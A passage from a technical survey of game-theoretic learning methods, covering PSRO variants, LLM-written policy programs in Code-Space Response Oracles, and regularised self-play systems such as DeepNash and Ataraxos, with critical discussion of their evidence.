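A better meta-solver can reduce the number of policies that PSRO needs, but each policy still takes a full training run, and PSRO must also simulate games to fill in its payoff table. Several methods since 2020 reduce either the training or the simulation. The most recent ones replace the training run with a language model that writes the response as a program.

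### Counting the games

Suppose each of two players ends up with $K$ policies. PSRO then needs $2K$ reinforcement-learning runs and a table with $K^2$ entries. If each run takes $E$ games and each entry takes $M$ games to estimate, the total is

$$2KE + K^2M.$$

The table costs more than the training once $K$ exceeds $2E/M$.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles*, trained 100 policies for small poker games, with 10,000 games per run and 1,000 per table entry. With these settings, training both players takes 2 million games and the table takes 10 million, so the table dominates from about 20 policies onwards. (Their own total is 11 million, which seems to include the training of only one player.)

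The reverse is true in large games. If each response takes a million games, training takes 200 million and the table still takes 10 million. The table would then take more games than training only beyond 2,000 policies. A training game also takes more computation than a simulated one, because the learner has to update its network.

### Pipeline PSRO

PSRO trains its policies one after another because each new policy responds to the finished versions of the earlier ones. *Pipeline PSRO* (McAleer, Fox and colleagues, 2020) starts training later policies before the earlier ones are finished. With three workers, the first trains policy 1 against the starting policy. The second trains policy 2 against the equilibrium of the restricted game between the starting policy and policy 1, and the third trains policy 3 against the equilibrium of the restricted game among the starting policy, policy 1 and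 policy 2. When policy 1's improvement falls below a set threshold, the algorithm freezes it and its worker starts policy 4. Policy 2, already partly trained, then continues training against a fixed target.

Pipeline PSRO freezes only the lowest policy still in training, and that policy faces only frozen opponents, as in ordinary PSRO, so the convergence argument still applies. It does not apply to deep cognitive hierarchies, the parallel version from 2017, because that algorithm keeps training every level, and a change in an early policy can upset all the later ones. On random payoff tables, McAleer and colleagues found that deep cognitive hierarchies rarely got close to equilibrium unless they carefully reduced the learning rate. Pipeline PSRO got close, and did so faster with more workers.

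McAleer and colleagues ran their large test on Barrage Stratego, a short version of Stratego with a game tree of roughly $10^{50}$ nodes, in which players can't see the ranks of each other's pieces. They trained a single population for both seats, using a network that takes the player's seat as input, and found this more efficient than training two. They report that Pipeline PSRO beat all existing Barrage bots. Those bots relied on tree search and could not beat even intermediate human players, so this was a weak test. The NeurIPS meta-review of *Pipeline PSRO* (2020) suggested mentioning another Barrage program, Probe, and explaining why it could not serve as a benchmark. As with NFSP's poker matches, these wins are little evidence of how exploitable the agent is.

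Pipeline PSRO shortens training time but doesn't reduce the total computation. It trains at least as many policies as PSRO, and some of the early training is against opponents that will soon change. McAleer and colleagues therefore expect the speed-up to grow more slowly than the number of workers.

### Neural population learning

Freezing a policy when it stops improving is risky because there is no efficient way to tell whether it is a best response or merely stuck, as Liu, Marris and colleagues (2022) point out in *NeuPL*. They also object to relearning basic skills for every new policy. Their method, neural population learning (NeuPL), keeps the whole population in one network and continues to train all of it.

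The network has two inputs: what the player has observed, and the mixture it should respond to. Policy $i$ is whatever the network does when the second input is the mixture $\sigma_i$. For rock-paper-scissors, starting from rock, the mixtures that imitate double oracle are the rows of

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\ \tfrac13&\tfrac13&\tfrac13&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first policy is fixed, and the second responds to it. If these two play rock and paper, the third responds only to paper, because the equilibrium between them puts all its weight there. The fourth responds to an equal mixture of the other three. In Liu and colleagues' run on rock-paper-scissors, the first three policies each came to play a different action, and the fourth came to train against a mixture of them.

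The population grows automatically up to a preset maximum. If the latest policy gets no weight in the equilibrium, the next row is the same as the current one, and the network produces the same policy twice. NeuPL can also fill in the payoff table without simulating games, by predicting payoffs from the value estimates it already learns during training.

The convergence proof relies on the order of the rows. The first policy never changes, so the second can settle, then the third, and so on. With enough rows, the population contains an equilibrium. The proof also requires the meta-solver to always return the same equilibrium for the same table. Otherwise an early policy's target could keep changing, one of the faults McAleer and colleagues found in deep cognitive hierarchies.

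Liu and colleagues also tested NeuPL on simulated football and on a version of rock-paper-scissors in which agents move around and must infer what their opponent is doing. They report that it outperformed PSRO with a Nash meta-solver and found ways to beat strong opponents that comparable methods missed. New strategies became easier to find as the population grew. A shared network also learned fastest at first in the later Goofspiel tests of Global PSRO.

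The drawback is that training one policy can change the stored ones, because they all share the same weights. The payoffs are also predictions, which may be wrong. A follow-up, Simplex-NeuPL, sometimes trains the network against randomly drawn mixtures of policies as well. According to a survey of self-play by Zhang and colleagues, this is meant to prepare the network for a wider range of opponents, including weaker ones.

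### Efficient PSRO

Efficient PSRO removes the payoff table. Like anytime PSRO, which appeared at about the same time, it adjusts the opponent's mixture while the response network trains. It updates the mixture using the results of the training games, without running separate simulations. When a new policy joins the population, the algorithm sets the new weights so that the mixture starts about as good as the old one. Zhou and colleagues also train several responses at once, as Pipeline PSRO does.

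In Kuhn and Leduc poker, they report exploitability similar to that of earlier versions of PSRO, with a more than 50-fold reduction in running time. They also report a more than 10-fold reduction in games compared with versions that don't train in parallel. Dropping the table could account for nearly all of the reduction in games, since by their count it cuts the total from 11 million to 1 million. In a large game, where each response takes a million games, dropping the table would save only about 5%.

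Parallel training seems to help with exploration as well as speed. In one test game, good play requires visiting seven separate regions of a plane. Efficient PSRO reached the centres of all seven, but without parallel training it reached none.

The method handles only two players. Its proven convergence rate includes a term for the response network that depends on the number of policies in the full game. That term is justified only if the network learns with low regret, which deep reinforcement learning does not guarantee.

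### Joint experience best response

In ordinary PSRO, each player's best response is trained on a separate set of games. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) record one set of games in which all players use their current mixtures, and compute every player's best response from those games. With $n$ players, this divides the number of training games by $n$.

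The recorded games may not include the actions that a best response would use. Suppose both players of rock-paper-scissors have stored only rock and paper. Both choose paper at the restricted equilibrium, so every recorded game is paper against paper, and nothing in the data shows that scissors would win.

Bighashdel and colleagues tried three remedies. In the first, the new policy copies the current mixture wherever the record has too few examples of an action. The second adds exploration by having each player depart from their mixture with probability $\delta$ at each decision, either by acting at random or by using the response currently in training. The third returns to ordinary PSRO training every few rounds.

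They ran 100 rounds of Kuhn and Leduc poker with 10,000 games per response, so PSRO used 2 million training games and the new method used 1 million. In Kuhn poker, where the record covers every situation, even the plain version stayed close to PSRO. In Leduc poker it stalled at a higher exploitability. The cautious remedy helped only somewhat, even though the researchers picked its best threshold in every round. Random exploration worked best at $\delta = 0.1$, and above 0.4 it did worse than no exploration. Exploring with the response in training worked best at $\delta = 0.5$ and came close to PSRO. Adding ordinary training every tenth round closed the remaining gap and brought the total to about 1.1 million games.

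By the accompanying theorem, if each response is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal against the exploring opponents, no player can gain more than $\varepsilon + 2R\delta$ by deviating from the final mixtures, where $R$ is the range of the payoffs. At $\delta = 0.5$ the second term equals $R$, the most any player could gain, so the theorem is of little help at that setting. The proof also treats exploring with probability $\delta$ at each decision as exploring in a share $\delta$ of games. With $\delta = 0.1$ and five decisions, a player explores at least once in 41% of games, so the bound can be too small for games with several moves.

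Whether it is better to save training games or table games depends on the size of the game. These totals are for 100 policies per player and 1,000 games per table entry, assuming that all three methods need equally many policies and equally long training:

| Method | 10,000 games per response | 1 million games per response |
|---|---|---|
| PSRO | 12 million | 210 million |
| Efficient PSRO | 2 million | 200 million |
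| Joint experience | 11 million | 110 million |

### Code-Space Response Oracles

Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, replace reinforcement learning with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, that writes each response as a Python program. Their method, CSRO, keeps PSRO's payoff table and equilibrium mixture. Each round works as follows:

1. Play the stored programs against one another and find an equilibrium mixture.
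2. Prompt the model with the rules, the required format of the program and a description of the opponents, and ask for a best response. The description can be the opponents' source code or a summary in plain language, which a language model can write.
3. Measure the new program's average payoff against the mixture.
4. Refine the program if necessary, then add it to the population.

Hennes and colleagues compared three versions of the last step. The zero-shot version keeps the first program. Linear refinement generates another program as long as the current one loses to the mixture, up to ten times. The third version uses AlphaEvolve, the evolutionary program search that also found SHOR-PSRO, to look for the program with the highest payoff.

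The first game was rock-paper-scissors repeated for 1,000 throws. After 20 rounds of CSRO, the final mixtures played 43 bots from past programming competitions, which range from "always rock" to programs that combine many predictors. The scores are net wins per match:

| Method | Average result | Worst loss to any bot | Average minus worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSRO, AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
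| CSRO, linear refinement, source code of top five opponents | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| CSRO, linear refinement, summaries | 99.3 | 31.6 | 67.7 |
| CSRO, zero-shot, summaries | 130.2 | 66.7 | 63.5 |
| PSRO with deep reinforcement learning | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |
| Gemma 3 language model, 27 billion parameters | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |
| Chinchilla language model, 70 billion parameters | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
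| Contextual regret minimisation | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |

The two language-model agents predict the opponent's next throw from the history and play the action that beats it, rather than writing a program. This takes 1,000 model calls per match, while a CSRO program needs none once it is written. Linear refinement generates at most 11 programs per round, or 220 in the whole run.

Random play breaks even on average, so a small worst loss is easy to achieve by itself. It is harder to beat weak bots without becoming predictable. PSRO with deep reinforcement learning did much worse than random play would, so CSRO's lead over it is weak evidence. CSRO did not beat the strongest of the other agents. Its best score of 122.1 was the highest of 14 variants tested on the same bots, so it is probably slightly too high.

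The language model's training data may have covered these bots or their strategies, as Hennes and colleagues partly acknowledge. The model still needed the prompt to identify its opponents. When the prompt left them out, the average result was a respectable 135.3, but the worst loss rose to 614.2.

The second game was Leduc poker, repeated for 100 hands. The three test opponents were a player that always calls, one that folds whenever it can, and a near-equilibrium player computed with CFR+, a form of counterfactual regret minimisation.

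| Method | Average result | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| CSRO, AlphaEvolve | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| CSRO, linear refinement | 43.8 | 9.8 |
| CSRO, zero-shot | 40.4 | 19.6 |
| PSRO with deep reinforcement learning | 13.3 | 58.4 |
| CFR+ | 39.8 | 0.0 |

A more thorough search helped here. The AlphaEvolve version also won 110 per match against the player that always calls, compared with 62 for CFR+, because its programs adapt to their opponent. The worst loss was always to the near-equilibrium player, which does not try to exploit anyone, so an opponent trained to beat these programs could win much more.

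### Solvers against problem instances

The same loop works when one side writes problems and the other solves them. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (Ke, Li and colleagues, 2026) pits a population of programs that solve optimisation problems against a population that generates hard instances. The payoff is the percentage by which the solver's answer is worse than a reference solution, which the solver tries to minimise and the generator to maximise. In each of eight rounds, a language model (DeepSeek-V3.2) searches for a new program for each side to respond to the other side's equilibrium mixture.

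They compared the resulting solvers with those that the same search found on a fixed distribution of problems. These are three of their results, as percentages above the reference:

| Problem | Fixed distribution | Co-evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Packing bins, hard instances with items arriving from small to large | 40.02 | 12.45 |
| Travelling salesman, over 1,000 cities | 4.20 | 3.00 |
| Vehicle routing, the "X" benchmark | 25.71 | 13.65 |

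On the travelling salesman problem, Ke and colleagues also tried a version that kept only the latest solver and the latest generator. It did better than training on a fixed distribution but worse than the full method, especially on larger instances. Because the program search was the same, this is direct evidence that storing past programs helps. Their evidence of convergence is weaker. Estimated exploitability generally fell over the rounds, but the estimates came from the same kind of program search that produced the solvers, so they may miss weaknesses that the original search also missed.

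### Policies against environments

In *COvolve*, Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026) use GPT-5.2 to write both control policies and the environments that test them, including mazes with locked doors, obstacle courses and city driving. The model writes each new environment in response to the equilibrium mixture of all stored policies, but writes each new policy in response to only the newest environment. Solving for the equilibrium then gives the mixture of policies with the best worst-case success rate over all environments so far.

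The convergence argument for double oracle doesn't cover this arrangement, because the policy side never computes a response to a mixture of environments. It could therefore miss, in every round, a single policy that handles all of them moderately well. In practice, the mixture of policies could still solve old environments that the latest policy no longer could.

The mixture made little difference on standard tests not used in training. In three mazes, both the mixture and the latest policy succeeded every time. On an unfamiliar driving map, the mixture succeeded 71% of the time and the latest policy 62%, but these are averages over only two training runs, which differed by several percentage points. An equal mixture of all policies succeeded only 13% of the time, so the weights matter a great deal when mixing policies.

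An environment designer can also win by writing a task that nobody can complete. Every policy then has a success rate of zero on that task, so every mixture has the same worst case, and the equilibrium no longer favours good policies over bad ones. Sygkounas and colleagues avoid this by requiring environments to use prewritten functions that ensure a solution exists. Ke and colleagues reduce the problem with a payoff that compares the solver with a reference solution to the same instance.

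### What readable programs gain

When an opponent's policy is written as a program, a language model writing the next response can reason about it directly, which it cannot do with a neural network's weights. People can read the program too. The best rock-paper-scissors program that Hennes and colleagues found combines 32 predictors of the opponent's next throw and weights each by the fifth power of its recent score, so it quickly shifts to whichever is working. One predictor estimates how the opponent is modelling the program. Someone could make the player less aggressive by changing the exponent.

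Reading the code is safer than trusting its comments. In the best Leduc program, a comment says the function for starting a new hand adapts the player's "bravery", but the function only records where each player sits.

The Leduc program also has a weakness that is visible in its code but not in the match results. It always takes the action with the highest estimated payoff, so an opponent who had the code and remembered the match could work out what the program would do with each possible card and use its actions to narrow down which card it holds.

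### Why there is no bound on the response

CSRO can estimate a new program's payoff against the current equilibrium mixture $\sigma$, but not the highest payoff any program could get, so it can't measure how far the new program is from optimal. Deep reinforcement learning has the same problem. Searching longer, as AlphaEvolve does, can improve the program but doesn't show how much better it could get. Repeated attempts by the same language model may also reveal less than they seem to, because they probably miss the same strategies.

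Linear refinement stops as soon as the program no longer loses to $\sigma$, rather than maximising its payoff. In a symmetric zero-sum game, any stored program with positive weight in $\sigma$ earns zero against $\sigma$, so a copy of one would meet this condition and add nothing to the population.

A theorem from McAleer and colleagues' Pipeline PSRO paper partly justifies such a lenient test. If the population lacks some of the policies that a full equilibrium $\sigma^*$ mixes, then at least one of the missing policies does not lose to $\sigma$. This is because $\sigma^*$ earns at least zero against anything, while the policies already in the population earn at most zero against $\sigma$. If all the missing policies lost to $\sigma$, then $\sigma^*$ would lose to it too. So while part of the equilibrium is missing, there is always a useful program that passes the test, but the language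 model is not guaranteed to write it.

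## Regularised self-play without a population, 2022 to 2026

Fictitious play, double oracle and PSRO avoid cycling by training against old policies. A single policy can also approach equilibrium by playing only against itself, if the learning rule keeps pulling it towards a reference policy. This pull is regularisation, like the penalty added to follow-the-leader to give it low regret.

### Magnetic mirror descent

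Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, studied a simple version called magnetic mirror descent. Let $\pi_t$ be a player's current policy and $q_t(a)$ the expected payoff of action $a$ against the opponent's current policy. The next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi} \Big\{ \sum_a \pi(a)\,q_t(a) \;-\; \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t) \Big\}.$$

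The KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}$, measures how much two policies differ and is zero only if they are the same. The first term of the update favours actions that earn more. The second pulls the policy towards a reference policy $\rho$, the "magnet", which often gives every action equal probability. The third keeps the new policy close to the current one, and a smaller $\eta$ means smaller steps.

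The solution has a simple form:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a) \;\propto\; \Big[\pi_t(a)\,\rho(a)^{\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta q_t(a)}\Big]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is the multiplicative-weights rule, under which generally only the average policies approach an equilibrium.

### From a cycle to a spiral

Suppose one policy plays both sides of rock-paper-scissors and chooses rock slightly too often. Paper then earns more than average and scissors less, so the update moves probability from scissors to paper. Soon paper is too common, which favours scissors, and then scissors is too common, which favours rock. The policy circles the equal mixture of the three moves. Each update moves it in a straight line tangent to the circle, so it ends up slightly further from the equal mixture than before.

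The pull shortens the distance to the equal mixture at every update. Close to equilibrium, one update multiplies that distance by

$$\frac{\sqrt{1+\eta^2/3}}{1+\alpha\eta}.$$

The numerator is the outward drift and the denominator is the pull. With $\eta = 0.1$, a full lap takes about 109 updates:

| Strength of the pull, $\alpha$ | Distance after one lap, as a share of the starting distance |
|---|---|
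| 0 | 120% |
| 0.01 | 107% |
| 0.02 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 41% |

A weak pull only slows the outward drift. The policy spirals inwards once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.017, or a sixth of the step size.

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, regularisation adds no error because the reference policy is also the equilibrium. If rock beating scissors is worth 2, the equilibrium becomes rock 1/4, paper 1/2, scissors 1/4, and the pull towards equal probabilities moves the policy away from it. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and small enough steps, the policy settles at about rock 27%, paper 50%, scissors 23%, which has an exploitability of 0.034.

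There are two ways to remove this error. One is to gradually weaken the pull towards the reference policy, with smaller steps to match. The other is to make the policy that has just converged the new reference and run the process again, which lowers exploitability to about 0.005.

### What is proved

Sokota and colleagues prove that, with exact updates on a payoff table, the current policies converge to a regularised equilibrium, in which each player's policy is the best possible against the other's once the penalty is included. Each update divides the divergence from this equilibrium by at least $1+\alpha\eta$, provided that $\eta \le \alpha/L^2$, where $L$ is the largest absolute payoff. The same result holds for sequential games if the algorithm updates the probabilities of whole sequences of actions and uses a suitable measure of distance.

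The theorem doesn't cover updating each information state separately, as reinforcement learning normally does, but that version still converged in four small games. When the pull towards the reference policy weakened over time, or the reference policy itself moved, it did about as well as counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) or better, although the improved version, CFR+, remained the strongest.

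Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *NashPG* that moving the reference converges to a Nash equilibrium if each round solves the regularised game exactly and uses the solution as the next reference. Every round then brings the policies closer to equilibrium in KL divergence or a similar measure. The theorem assumes the game has an equilibrium in the interior of the policy space, which for KL divergence means one that gives every choice positive probability. Kuhn's poker has no such equilibrium, since a player holding the 3 never folds.

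Neither proof covers a neural network that learns from sampled games. Yu and colleagues list NashPG, their neural version, as having no guarantee. Regularised self-play is no better off than NFSP or PSRO in this respect. Its practical advantage is that it outputs the current policy, so it doesn't need to store old networks or train another one to imitate their average.

### DeepNash

The first large success came in Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program called DeepNash with a related method, regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD). It repeats three steps:

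1. Change the payoffs. A player who chooses action $a$ pays $\eta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{reg}}(a)}$ to the opponent, where $\pi_{\text{reg}}$ is the reference policy and $\eta$ is now the strength of the pull. The game stays zero-sum, but using an action more often than the reference does becomes costly.
2. Run replicator dynamics on the changed game until the policies settle. The payments ensure that they do, and the distance to the end point shrinks exponentially.
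3. Make the result the new reference.

In their matching-pennies example, $\eta = 0.2$ and both players start by choosing heads 99.9% of the time. After the first round, one player chooses heads 90% of the time and the other 26%. Exploitability falls from almost 1 to about 0.63 after the first round and about 0.14 after the second. A larger $\eta$ makes each round faster and more stable but keeps the result closer to the old reference, so the method needs more rounds.

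DeepNash approximates these steps with a neural network. It uses earlier policies only to set the penalty, not as opponents. Perolat and colleagues rejected populations because representing a good policy might take an exponential number of best responses, each slow to train. They also considered training against past versions hard to tune, with little theoretical support.

Late in DeepNash's training, a step that the theory doesn't include removed moves with very low probability. Without this step, the network gave every legal move some probability, so an opponent could make harmless waiting moves until DeepNash blundered.

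DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website in April 2022 and placed third in its rankings. The paper says DeepNash converges to an approximate equilibrium, but its evidence is match results because no one can compute exploitability in Stratego. The opponents on Gravon also didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed policy, so they had no reason to look for a repeatable weakness.

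### Policy gradients against population methods

Sokota and colleagues also tested a neural version of magnetic mirror descent on two small board games with hidden moves. Against a trained attacker, it was much less exploitable than NFSP or ordinary PPO. But the researchers tuned only their own method and ran the others with default settings.

Rudolph and colleagues asked whether PPO had been a poor baseline only because nobody had tuned it properly for these games. Like magnetic mirror descent, PPO raises the probability of good actions and limits the size of each update. It also usually includes an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness and so works much like a pull towards equal probabilities. Rudolph and colleagues suggested that such methods, if tuned, would do at least as well as neural methods based on fictitious play, double oracle or counterfactual regret minimisation.

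To test this, they wrote software that computes exact exploitability for five games in under two minutes each. Earlier papers had mostly relied on games like Leduc poker, which has only 936 information states.

| Game | Information states | Value to the first player |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice, two five-sided dice each | 15.7 million | 0.02 |
| Dark Hex | 6.1 million | 1.00 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.3 million | 0.38 |
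| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 million | 0.67 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 million | 0.55 |

In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. All four board games use a three-by-three board, and neither player sees the other's moves. A player who tries to take an occupied space chooses again in the ordinary versions but loses the turn in the "abrupt" ones.

The comparison covered seven algorithms:

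- NFSP and PSRO in their original forms.
- ESCHER, a neural version of counterfactual regret minimisation.
- R-NaD, the method behind DeepNash.
- Three general policy-gradient methods: magnetic mirror descent, PPO and PPG, a variant of PPO.

For each algorithm and game, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 random settings with three random seeds each, for a total of 5,250 runs. They then ran the best five settings with ten new seeds each, adding 1,750 runs. Each run lasted 10 million steps, and the whole study took over 345,000 CPU hours.

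The three policy-gradient methods did about equally well, and none of the other four algorithms outperformed them. NFSP and R-NaD matched or came close to them in a few cases but were usually worse. PSRO was mostly uncompetitive, and ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. Matches between the trained policies gave a similar ranking.

PSRO did very poorly. In each of the four board games, its median setting ended with an exploitability of at least 0.98, where 1 is the worst possible. Even the 10th percentile was between 0.72 and 0.80. Training each response for 20 times as long raised the 10th percentile to between 0.88 and 0.97, probably because PSRO then had time for fewer responses. As in rock-paper-scissors, a double oracle run that stops early may still be highly exploitable.

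Dark Hex was a partial exception because PSRO found an equilibrium with some seeds. The first player can always win this game with a deterministic policy, so one good response may be enough for that player.

Slow convergence would probably have held back fictitious play even with perfect responses. Rudolph and colleagues also ran exact algorithms on the four board games for 512 iterations. In all but Dark Hex, fictitious play was 6 to 18 times as exploitable as counterfactual regret minimisation.

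An entropy bonus that was too small may explain PPO's weak results in earlier papers. On average, the policy-gradient methods did best with a coefficient between 0.05 and 0.2, but the defaults in seven popular libraries are between 0 and 0.01. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the policy also spiralled outwards when the pull was too weak.

### How far the comparison reaches

Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have proved their hypothesis. Four of their five games are similar. They tested only the original NFSP and PSRO, although dozens of variants exist. Their search may also have missed suitable settings for the other methods. In preliminary runs, every algorithm was still improving after 10 million steps, so the ranking could change with longer training.

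The design may also have favoured the policy-gradient methods. NFSP and PSRO learned their responses by deep Q-learning, so some of their disadvantage may come from the learner rather than their use of past policies. NFSP and PSRO also trained a separate network for each player, while the other methods trained one network for both. The default entropy setting came from the 2022 work on magnetic mirror descent, which had used two of the same games, whereas NFSP's defaults came from an example for Leduc poker. The random search varied most settings by at most a factor of eight in either direction.

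Even so, this is better evidence than a match record, because the researchers measured exploitability exactly, gave every method the same number of settings and steps, and published all the runs.

### Later tests

Later work has mostly used the new games to improve policy gradients. Yu and colleagues suspected that R-NaD had done badly because its learning rule was less mature than standard policy gradients, not because of its moving reference, so they combined a moving reference with ordinary policy-gradient updates. They report exploitability similar to or lower than that of earlier methods in Leduc poker, Dark Hex and phantom tic-tac-toe. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses three of the five games to study how policy-gradient methods estimate the value of an action.

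There seems to be no published test of newer versions of PSRO against tuned policy gradients on the five large games, so it is unclear how much of the gap they would close. Zhang and colleagues tested Global PSRO on none of the five, and their version of liar's dice had a single three-sided die per player. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) reports lower exploitability and shorter running times than anytime PSRO and Policy Space Diversity PSRO, but its tests used Leduc poker and Goofspiel. Both papers compare PSRO with other population methods.

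*BluffJAX* provides some evidence on whether a better learner would make NFSP competitive. It trained NFSP agents to play no-limit Texas hold'em with PPO as the response learner, then tested them against a trained copy of ReBeL, which combines self-play with search. The agents typically lost overall, despite training on twice as many samples as ReBeL. However, search gives ReBeL a major advantage, so the result provides little evidence about how NFSP compares with plain policy gradients.

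*How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026), a study of company takeover auctions, states that the latest policy of a policy-gradient method cycles and only the average converges. It therefore evaluates PPO by averaging the policies from the later part of each run. This is a sensible precaution when the regularisation is weak, and it is easy in games small enough to tabulate. With strong enough regularisation, the latest policy can converge too, as it does in rock-paper-scissors.

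### Ataraxos

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, November 2025) presented Ataraxos, the first program to beat a top human player at Stratego. The program won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4 against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion.

Ataraxos learned by playing its current policy, or a very recent one, against itself, without stored opponents or human games. One network arranges the pieces and another moves them. Training rewards the first for randomness and penalises the second for deviating from a simple reference policy, which picks a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for it.

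The researchers started training with strong regularisation and large updates, and reduced both over time. If they weakened the regularisation too fast, the program improved quickly at first but then lost its randomness, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit. If they weakened it too slowly, its play remained underdeveloped. In separate tests, removing the schedule for either the regularisation or the learning rate changed performance substantially.

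During a match, Ataraxos also searches before each move. A third network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program plays out each candidate move from many such predictions. It then uses the results as training data for one more magnetic mirror descent update, which applies only to that decision. The search added about 120 Elo points. Without the penalty for departing from the trained policy, the search made the program about 360 points weaker than it was with no search, because the search overfitted to the network's own way of playing.

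The training cost was low compared with DeepNash's:

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for two to three months | 16 H100 GPUs for a week, then 4 for four days |
| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 160 million |
| Results at world championship demonstrations | 19 wins, 9 losses (2023) | 38 wins, 2 losses (2025) |

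Sokota and colleagues estimated both costs, and the training time given for DeepNash is what one of its developers remembered. A faster simulator explains part of the saving, but not why Ataraxos needed about a thirtieth as many games.

The match was a harder test than DeepNash's games on Gravon. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, earned extra money for each win or draw, and had three weeks to look for weaknesses. But 20 games against one person can't rule out a weakness like KataGo's.

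The same techniques worked in Barrage Stratego, the short version of the game, in which Pipeline PSRO had beaten only other programs. Ataraxos won all four of its 50-game series against three of the top four human players. Against Niemeijer, the top-ranked player, it won 26 games, lost 21 and drew 3 without search, and won 31, lost 14 and drew 5 with search. These results show that strong play in this game doesn't require a population, though they aren't a controlled comparison with Pipeline PSRO, which is five years older.

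### The Generals.io agent

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players expand across a grid, see only the area around their territory and try to capture each other's base. The June 2026 paper *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* tests whether choosing opponents from a pool is necessary in such a game. Its agent always plays against its current policy, using PPO with an entropy bonus and a reward only for winning or losing. Early in training, the two bases start close together so that an unskilled agent sometimes captures one by chance.

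Training took seven days on four GPUs. The agent then played on the public ladder for two months, where it won 946 of 1,147 rated games and came first in all ten weekly rankings. It beat the player the community considers the best ever by 189 games to 67, and another leading player by 32 to 18. It also won 22 of 23 games against the best earlier learning agent, which had used human games, extra rewards and a population of three models. It lost the other game because of a connection failure.

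Past versions did affect the final agent in one way, because its weights are a moving average over roughly the last thousand training iterations. After the first few thousand iterations, this averaged network was on average 65 Elo points stronger than the latest network in direct matches. The researchers suggest that it retains the ability to play against opponents that the latest network no longer faces. Ataraxos also used such an average. Averaging weights is different from averaging policies, as fictitious play does, and no theorem links the averaged network to an equilibrium.

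The researchers' result shows that self-play against only the current policy can be enough to beat the best human players. They didn't train a second agent with the same method plus stored opponents, so stored opponents might still have helped. In AlphaStar's short runs, stored opponents helped mainly by preventing forgetting.

### What a population still offers

Tuned regularised self-play is now a better first choice than population methods for finding a strong policy in a two-player zero-sum game with a fast simulator. It trains one policy instead of a series of responses, and its results in large games are at least as good. Populations are still useful for other purposes.

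One advantage of keeping a population is that researchers can inspect it. PSRO's payoff table shows which policies beat which, and the equilibrium weights show whether old strategies still matter. Each round also trains an attacker against the current mixture, which gives a lower bound on the mixture's exploitability. Regularised self-play produces only a single network and a training curve, so researchers have to train an attacker separately to learn whether the policy has a serious weakness.

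Training against varied opponents helps when the goal is to win as much as possible against imperfect players. The poker agent in *AlphaExploitem* trained partly against flawed players and can see the earlier hands of a match. In Kuhn and Leduc poker, it learned to exploit weak opponents, including types it had not met in training, while playing more carefully against strong ones. Hiding the earlier hands removed this advantage.

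Variety may also matter when an agent has to cooperate with partners it didn't train with. Sokota and colleagues used their method to set new records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, but every player in those tests came from the same training run, so the scores don't show how well an agent would do with unfamiliar partners. Independent learners did badly with such partners in Lanctot and colleagues' laser-tag experiments.

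Finally, a population can use responses that no gradient method could produce. Magnetic mirror descent needs a policy whose probabilities it can adjust gradually, and there is no obvious way to move a Python program 1% closer to a reference policy. Double oracle only needs a new policy that earns more than the current mixture. That policy can come from an exact solver, as in the PSRO experiments of Li and colleagues, a search over police checkpoints, or a language model that writes code.
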